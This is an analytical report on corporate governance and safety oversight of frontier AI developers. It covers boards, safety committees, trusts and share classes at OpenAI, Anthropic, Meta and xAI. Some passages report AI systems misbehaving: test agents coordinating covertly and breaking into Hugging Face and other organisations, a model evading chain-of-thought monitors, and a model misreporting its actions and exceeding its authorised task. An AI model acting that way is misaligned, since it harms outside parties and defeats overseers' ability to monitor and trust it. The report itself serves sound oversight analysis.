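The foundation can remove the company's directors, but the overlap between the two boards weakens that power. In its September review, Not For Private Gain found that every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman sits on both. To remove the entire company board over a safety dispute, most of the foundation's directors would have to remove themselves.

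Some directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to do well. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Altman is the only director who is an employee, so OpenAI can probably say that most of its directors are independent. The memorandum lets the company's board decide which outside interests would compromise a director's judgement.

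Kolter's separate seat is meant to keep at least one person free of this conflict. He can observe the company's board but has no vote on it and doesn't serve its shareholders. The attorneys general wanted a second such director within a year. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) states the requirement as at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board.

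Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet the requirement, a few weeks before the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a foundation director and a non-voting observer at the company. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now-standard technique of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing frontier models. According to the foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role.

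In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he hoped to offer the committee expertise.

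He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a sensible standard, but outsiders can verify very little of what the committee does.

### What the committee is known to have done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the Musk trial. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. Kolter chairs the committee and was under oath, so his account deserves considerable weight. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, what worried it, or whether management would have found the same problems anyway.

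The public learned these details from testimony in a lawsuit Musk brought over something else. The committee may have intervened in later decisions without anyone outside OpenAI knowing, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that it didn't.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the cyberattack skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

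Not For Private Gain's account, which relies largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, describes several missed chances to stop the test. The agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't realise that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

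During testing, therefore, staff well below the board made the known decisions to continue. A veto over releases would not have helped, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. The committee's wider authority over development might have helped, but only if someone had told the committee about the message board or the crashed server, and no public record shows that anyone did.

OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. Kolter had still not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Christiano joined in September, according to Сизов.

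### The training pauses

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In late September, after more incidents came to light, OpenAI again halted training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

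Both pauses appear to have been management decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the summer pause, says only that "we" paused and restarted training. It doesn't mention the committee, and no public record shows the committee ordering either pause or approving the restart in August. The missing approval is more revealing than the missing orders, because pausing after a public embarrassment is fairly easy, while deciding that training is safe again is the kind of judgement an independent committee should check.

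### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyberattack skills. The rating meant that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. The company first gave access to a limited set of organisations and reserved the most powerful cyber features for a small group of testers.

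OpenAI had substantial evidence in favour of releasing Astra. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face breach, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

Astra behaved better in tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read for signs of bad behaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models.

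OpenAI also had no complete set of rules for the decision. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, and that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having updated the framework. Without an agreed standard, the decision depended much more on the judgement of whoever approved the release.

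OpenAI's two posts about the release don't name that person or body. The company writes "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, without mentioning Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the committee. If OpenAI followed its usual procedure, its leaders briefed the committee, which let the release proceed. No public record shows whether the committee asked about the weaker monitoring, attached conditions or simply agreed.

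### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

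Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that the company had concluded the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". No public record, including Jain's published remarks, shows the committee taking part. It could have demanded the cancellation, agreed with it or heard about it afterwards.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but he doesn't think a private company should make it. The best model on the market earns more money, and competitors can take advantage of a delay. OpenAI plans to keep using the same underlying model for future versions, and outsiders must take its word that it will fix the problems first.

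The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but much weaker evidence that anyone can restrain them, because management and the committee may have wanted the same thing. Kolter's two formal requests for delay are more relevant to whether anyone can do so, though less is known about them.

### Is the committee strong enough?

OpenAI's defenders can point to real improvements since 2023. The committee can stop a model without dismissing anyone, which avoids provoking the kind of revolt that brought Altman back. A signed agreement with a state attorney general sets out its power. Kolter and Christiano can both challenge a technical argument, and neither votes on the company's board. When the attorneys general approved the restructuring, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*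 (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The critics mostly accept that the committee has this power but doubt that it is equipped to use it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. During the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a foundation whose committee can overrule the company on safety, though he was answering a question about safety research and his words may not reflect his full view of the foundation's role.

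Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she worries that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Separate directors solve only part of this problem, because the foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. Even a director who serves only the foundation knows that a long halt could shrink the money available for its charitable work. The rule that the committee may consider only the mission on safety matters is meant to exclude this concern, but nobody can check whether a director has set it aside.

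The critics are most persuasive about disclosure. OpenAI could say when the committee asked for a delay, whether the committee approved the August restart and how many staff it has, without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. The memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its mission every year, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include these details. The committee is meant to reduce the public's need to trust OpenAI, but until the company provides these details, the committee's supporters are asking the public to take its work on trust.

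In November 2026, a year after his office signed the memorandum, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet.

OpenAI has since announced agreements with four external assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get what it calls "deep access" to its models and internal systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage for which the committee's public record is especially thin. The assessors could give the committee the independent information it needs, provided their findings reach it directly rather than through a management summary.

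A stock market listing would put new pressure on the committee. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the foundation's control and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Even if they do, halting a release could wipe billions off the company's market value within hours, whereas in 2023 investors and employees needed several days to organise against the board.

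## Who can stop a model at Anthropic?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, while OpenAI is still planning its stock market listing. Public investors who dislike a delayed model can sell their shares, but they cannot vote out the people who delayed it. Anthropic's seven co-founders control most ordinary shareholder decisions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, neither group appears to have an explicit right to halt a particular model, so anyone who wants to overrule management has to go through the board.

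### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it explained that being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. A director who neglects the public therefore answers only to shareholders, who may profit from that neglect.

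The trust is meant to be a shareholder with different motives from the others. It holds a special share that carries votes for directors but no right to the company's profits. Legally it is a purpose trust, so the trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and that aim matches the company's own. Anthropic wanted the trustees to think about extreme events, for instance by making sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before racing to sell it. It didn't expect them to interfere in everyday business.

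In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and the company promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it wasn't yet ready to recommend it to others.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which formally keeps founders and investors out of later appointments. It also means a trustee who falls out with the others could be gone within a year, and nobody outside the group can vote for a replacement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) notes that the trust agreement may contain further rules on selection, and complains that neither this agreement nor a related voting agreement was public.

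Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from the original five trustees. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the other trustees in late October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month. One seat was empty.

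Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. These four trustees cover AI safety much less well than the other three areas. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now helps oversee OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stubbs is used to judging technical evidence, but he would probably still need an expert's help to decide whether testers had tried hard enough to get around a biology filter.

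### What the trustees can do, and what they are told

The trust can elect and remove directors, and Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. A spokesperson confirmed this in 2023 for TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* and added that the trust couldn't dismiss any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus.

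The trustees could try to stop a model indirectly by asking the directors they elected to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would. The founders couldn't use their special share to block the replacements, because it carries no vote on the trust's seats. But the trustees would have to find willing directors during a dispute, when a launch might be only days away.

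They would also have to know about the problem in time. Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions that could significantly change the company. The examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Selling access to a model isn't obviously a transfer of it, so the trust may not be entitled to advance notice of an ordinary launch.

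Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has gone further. The October 2024 version required management, when it decided to proceed with a model that needed a safeguards decision, to share that decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust before moving forward. The trustees would then have learned of the biology model before customers got it, but only after management had decided to proceed.

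Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits the trust with more power, including the ability to block important company decisions. Anthropic's own accounts mention that the trust receives notice and gives advice, but they don't mention a veto. The article may mean only that the trust can block decisions through the directors it elects, although unpublished terms could give it more power.

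### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026, describes five classes of stock, which separate votes from profits almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
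| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders' control depends most on the single Class F share. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so the public in effect decides.

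The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If only three remained, two could presumably direct most of the general votes in a company worth over a trillion dollars.

Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still keep this power. All seven have pledged to donate 80 per cent, which weakens their financial reason to rush a model out. But a founder with almost no stock left could still help outvote every other shareholder.

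When Class F ends, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. The trust's Class T share doesn't expire, so the trustees will gain power relative to everyone else as the founders leave.

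### Who elects each director?

Anthropic's board has seven seats. In early October 2026, according to loops, common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, while preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. By elimination, it also appears to have elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The seventh seat belonged to the trust but had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Since the listing, the founders' Class F share has controlled elections for the three seats the trust does not fill.

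Reports conflict on whether the trust fully controls its fourth seat or needs the consent of a committee that the founders influence. The prospectus suggests full control. According to its cover page, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board, or at least four of the seven seats. The cover page does not mention a committee's consent, although "generally" leaves room for an exception.

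Without a fourth trust director, the board that loops described could split three to three. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to hold back the biology model and the other three had wanted to release it, Amodei could have decided whether to release it. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, which it had left open for more than four months.

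Even when the board is full, the trust's directors have a majority of only one. If one of them sides with the founders, the trustees lose the vote and must either accept the result or replace that director.

### Could the founders remove the trust?

When Anthropic set up the trust, it included provisions it called "failsafe", which let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajorities would grow along with the trust's power. Anthropic's reason was that it might have got the design wrong and need to fix it.

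A commonly reported figure for the final threshold is 85 per cent. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counted towards it, they would also need about 70 per cent of the Class A holders' votes (34.9 of their 49.9 percentage points).

But the founders also hold Class A shares. Financial Express reports that each has 1.6 per cent of the total vote through individual holdings after the listing. Together, these holdings add about 11 points and take the founders to roughly 61 per cent. They would then need about 24 of the remaining 39 points, or about 61 per cent of everyone else's votes. Large investors might well supply those votes if the trust were holding back a lucrative model.

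However, the 85 per cent rule may not apply to the listed company. The cover page of the prospectus gives no threshold for removing the trust. In the charter that applied in early October, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust, and reasoned that any such mechanism must have been in the unpublished trust agreement.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would give a purpose to Class E, whose holders vote only on limited matters. His reading is more reliable than the older figure because it is based on the filing itself. It also implies that employees are a more important check than outside investors.

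Employees might use that vote well. They know more about the models than investors do, and many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety. A founder who wanted to weaken the trust would have to persuade them. But employees may also own valuable Class A stock, so many would get richer if the launch went ahead. That gives them the same reason to side with management that OpenAI's employees had in 2023.

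### Who makes the release decision?

According to Stokel-Walker, the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told him he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carried out the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the trust but didn't need approval from either. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but Frazier's comment suggests that neither the rewrite nor the listing clearly gave the board the final decision.

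The officer is a weaker check than the title suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders and members of Founder LLC, so two of the seven people who share control of the Class F vote would have judged the biology model. Giving the role to a chief science officer also fits badly with the EU code's separation of monitoring from research.

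Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has run a drug company, so he presumably knows a good deal about trials, side effects and regulators who can refuse a product. But neither man is known for AI research, so the committee has no one comparable to Zico Kolter at OpenAI. A committee can't easily claim a power that the full board hasn't clearly reserved. To stop a launch, the committee would probably do best to persuade two more directors and have the board instruct the chief executive.

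The directors who would cast those votes are less financially independent of Anthropic than the trustees are. Hastings holds 9,410 shares as restricted stock units, according to Financial Express, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the listing. Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of stock. Hastings wouldn't personally receive the charitable fund's gains, but a long halt could still mean much less money for a cause he cares about.

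Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a controlled company, which The Standard attributes to the trust's power over the board. Anthropic's nominating and governance committee therefore doesn't have to be independent, and the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on it. Such committees usually propose board candidates, so she can help shape the list of future directors, although the trust presumably remains free to choose other people for its own seats.

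For the biology model, the steps would look something like this:

1. The testing team reports that volunteers can get dangerous help from the model.
2. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive judge whether the new filter is sufficient.
3. If they decide to go ahead, they inform the board and the trust.
4. The board can order a delay by majority vote, which requires four directors if all seven seats are filled.
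5. If the board won't act, the trustees can replace the directors they elect and hope that the new ones will.

Each step after the second is slower and more disruptive than the one before it. The trustees have no direct power over individual launches, so if they objected to a model, they would have to contest who sits on the board.

### Mythos Preview and the breaches during tests

In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack skills, and gave up some sales by doing so. This is evidence that its managers take dangerous capabilities seriously, but much weaker evidence about the trust. Management chose the restriction and defended it in public, so the case doesn't show whether the directors or trustees would have imposed it on an unwilling chief executive.

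Later incidents put more strain on the company's oversight. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

The company responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company.

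These are substantial measures, but it is unclear what part the board or the trust played in them. The safety and risk committee may have ordered the pause, approved the restart or only received an update. The trust's known right to advance notice wouldn't have helped, because the accident wasn't planned. As at OpenAI, the harm came from testing, while the clearest duties to inform the board and the trust applied to decisions about whether to proceed with a model.

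It would be useful to know when the directors first heard about the April tests. If they heard within days, the company's reporting system worked even though its technical controls failed. But if they didn't hear until late July, management had been running similar tests for months without their supervision. Now that the directors know, Delaware's oversight duty makes it much riskier for them to ignore another similar warning.

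### Protection from investors, but not from founders

Anthropic's main argument for its structure is that safety can be expensive and shareholders may not want to pay for it. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus warns that the company may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public benefit purpose, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. Investors in an ordinary listed company could respond by electing new directors, but Anthropic's founders and the trust can ignore investors who object.

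The founders also argue that they are unusually suited to this responsibility. They left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's plan, which spreads power among seven people, with SpaceX's listing, which concentrated it in Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive would have to persuade three colleagues, and so would be more constrained than a chief executive with sole control.

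That constraint depends on the colleagues disagreeing with Dario Amodei. Two of the seven are siblings, some have known each other for more than a decade, and all help run the company. They might resist him if he abandoned the mission, but they are less likely to notice a mistake they all share, such as believing that Anthropic must release a risky model because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

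The trust is supposed to provide an outside view, so it matters a great deal how its trustees are chosen. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about independence. Turnover since then has weakened the founders' direct link to the trustees, but trustees who choose their own successors tend to choose people they find congenial.

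*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It also accuses Anthropic of having used hidden non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. If former staff can't speak freely, trustees lose a source of information that doesn't pass through management. The charge of investor influence is harder to sustain now that public investors can't win a vote against the founders. Those investors can still influence the company through its share price, which helps determine the value of employees' stock and the cost of raising money for computing power.

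Bilanz reported four days before the filing that the trust's terms were undisclosed, and it was reasonable then to complain about the secrecy. The prospectus has since made the share classes and the trust's power to elect directors much clearer. Only full publication of the trust and voting agreements would show whether the trustees have promised to choose directors in a particular way.

The deepest disagreement is over what would happen in a crisis. TIME reported that after Sam Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel's assurance appeals to investors, but it should worry anyone who wants the trust to be able to stop the company, because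 trustees who could never cause a confrontation with the company couldn't stop it.

### The position since the listing

After the listing, the founders still hold 50.1 per cent of general votes, and the trust can still elect four of seven directors. But because the shares are now publicly traded, investors would sell within minutes if the trustees replaced a director over a dangerous model, and employees would see how much money the dispute was costing them before the new director had attended a meeting.

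Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee that could serve as the independent board committee the White House accord calls for. Narasimhan and Liddell would then receive reports from outside auditors as well as from management. To stop a model based on those reports, they would still need at least two more votes on a full board.

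## What oversight exists at Google, Meta, xAI and other developers?

Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have nothing like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Their founders hold most of the votes and can choose the whole board. Mark Zuckerberg has 61 per cent of Meta's votes but only about 13 per cent of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Elon Musk has 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about 53 per cent of Alphabet's. All of them own shares that carry ten votes each, while the shares ordinary investors can buy carry one vote or none.

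### What independent directors can do under a founder

Independent directors keep their legal powers even when a founder controls the votes. A majority of Meta's board could order Zuckerberg to hold back a model, or dismiss him as chief executive. But he would still own his shares, and Meta's directors stand for election every year, so he could replace everyone who had voted against him. Sam Altman needed investors and employees to force his return after OpenAI's board dismissed him, whereas Zuckerberg could force his own return with his shareholder votes.

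Directors in this position can still ask awkward questions, insist on an outside test or resign in public. Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can add items to the board's agenda and call special meetings on his own authority. These powers help directors find out about a dangerous model, but they don't help much if Zuckerberg has heard the objections and still wants to release it.

Founder control can also support safety, as Anthropic's founders argue, and Meta's board says it lets the company focus on the long term. But it protects reckless decisions as much as careful ones. Outside investors seem unconvinced. According to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, 88 per cent of them supported equal voting rights in 2025.

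### Where AI fits on Meta's board

Eleven of Meta's twelve directors count as independent, although Nasdaq would let Meta have fewer because it is a controlled company. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), six of the eleven hold senior positions at companies that buy advertising from Meta. The board decided that these ties don't interfere with the six directors' judgement.

Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees generative AI as part of "product compliance", together with cybersecurity and the well-being of young users. It also handles the accounts, tax, internal audit and the privacy programme that Meta runs under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The committee was created in June 2025 and met five times by the end of that year. Since May 2026 its members have been a former McKinsey partner, eBay's chief financial officer, and a former energy trader who now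 runs a philanthropic organisation. They should be able to understand an audit report, but none of them has a background in AI research. Because the committee supervises both internal audit and AI, an auditor's finding about a model would go directly to the directors who oversee AI, which is an advantage.

It is less clear whether the committee's responsibility begins before a model becomes a product. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024), written for one of its predecessors, covered AI "development and implementation". The proxy statement's summary of the new committee's duties mentions only generative AI. The difference may be only in wording, but it could matter, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

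Meta also has a risk and strategy committee, but its main job is to review business strategy and advise the board on balancing growth against risk, not to oversee dangerous capabilities. It met only twice in 2025.

Neither committee's listed duties include approving or halting a model. According to the proxy statement, senior management is responsible for identifying and assessing the main risks and reporting the most significant ones. Under the 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. If the hypothetical biology model belonged to Meta, the audit and privacy committee might hear about the volunteers' results, but Meta wouldn't need the committee's consent to launch the model.

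### Meta's child-safety settlement

Meta's record on child safety shows how a founder-controlled board can respond to years of public warnings. On August 26, 2026, just over a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hidden the risks. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the deal includes 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Zuckerberg had been due to testify, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

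Investors had been raising child safety with Meta since 2019. *Shareholders Warned Meta’s Board About Child Safety Seven Years Ago* (2026), an account by the campaign group As You Sow, describes the 2020 annual meeting, where a woman told the board that an abuser had groomed her over Facebook as a teenager and asked the directors to do more to protect children. Meta promised reforms, and As You Sow withdrew its own proposal. The group decided that the reforms had not materialised, and shareholders filed another proposal in December 2021. As You Sow says that 63.1 per cent of independent shareholders supported this one, but that Zuckerberg's votes reduced the official result to 19 per cent.

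As You Sow oversimplifies when it blames the $17 billion on founder control. The 2021 proposal asked for a report on hate speech, disinformation, incitement to violence, and harm to public health or personal safety, but it wasn't specifically about children. Still, proposals on child safety won up to 59 per cent of the independent vote, according to Proxy Impact, which helps investors file and vote on such proposals.

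Shareholder proposals of this kind are usually advisory, so directors of an ordinary company could also have ignored a majority vote, but they would have risked losing their seats at the next election. Meta's directors did not face that risk as long as Zuckerberg agreed with them.

The last vote, three months before the settlement, is harder to blame on Zuckerberg because the board would have won without his shares. In May 2026 investors asked Meta to report on whether it could link executives' pay to child safety. Supporting the proposal, Proxy Impact (2026) warned of a European fine of up to $12 billion and cited reports that Meta's AI chatbots had engaged in sexual roleplay with minors. The board replied that its compensation committee was best placed to decide on pay. The proposal received 3.4 per cent of the vote (corpgov, *Meta AGM Results*). Excluding Zuckerberg's shares would raise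 that to only about a tenth, so most outside investors also rejected the proposal, though they may have disliked this particular remedy rather than its purpose.

The 2024 charter of a Meta board committee covered young users' well-being as well as AI. Children's safety was on a committee's agenda and in the board's annual letter to shareholders, but Meta made its largest commitments only after the trial had begun. An outsider can therefore conclude little from finding a subject in a charter. The 2024 charter also can't show that the committee failed to prevent the conduct the states complained about, because they had already sued in 2023.

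Some of those commitments change who receives information about safety. Meta must hire an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", according to the announcement quoted in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). That auditor can speak directly to the attorneys general, whereas under the White House accord a developer's auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board. An auditor who finds that the board has ignored a serious failure needs to be able to tell someone the founder can't replace. Meta's settlement makes this possible for child safety, but it doesn't cover dangerous capabilities in Meta's models.

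The money may have less effect on the board, since $17 billion over ten years is about 2 per cent of Meta's 2025 operating income each year. Meta owes about 30 per cent of it only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and pay a matching sum, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Agrees To $17B Settlement In Social Media Addiction Trial*. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argued that the framework would succeed only if other platforms followed. Developers who worry about being the only one to hold back a model have the same problem.

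### Lawsuits against a founder's board

Shareholders can sue Zuckerberg over his duties as a director despite his voting power. In November 2025 he and other current and former Meta leaders agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders in Delaware, according to Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*. The shareholders, who had originally sought $8 billion, argued that Meta's leaders had failed in their oversight while the company repeatedly violated privacy law. The case ended before Zuckerberg, Meta director Marc Andreessen or former Meta director Reed Hastings, who now sits on Anthropic's board, had to testify.

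The settlement is good evidence that the oversight duty has some force even where a founder controls the election of directors. The board also agreed to change its rules on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. But the settlement doesn't establish that anyone breached a duty, and the directors' liability insurance covered the payment.

Texas law allows shareholding thresholds that would make it much harder for SpaceX's shareholders to bring such a case. *Letter to SpaceX re*, a joint letter from Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, officials responsible for public pension funds in New York and California, cites analysts who believe the thresholds effectively rule out these suits.

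### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and board chairman, and the plans for its listing included a nine-seat board, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The company has claimed exemptions, which Meta chose not to use, from the requirements to have a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* reports that only the audit committee must consist entirely of independent directors.

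xAI's 2025 risk policy said the company intended to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Suppose one of them objected to releasing the biology model. Musk could overrule the objection as chief executive and then chair the board meeting that reviewed his decision. The directors would also have rockets and satellites to supervise, so a disputed capability test might get very little of their time.

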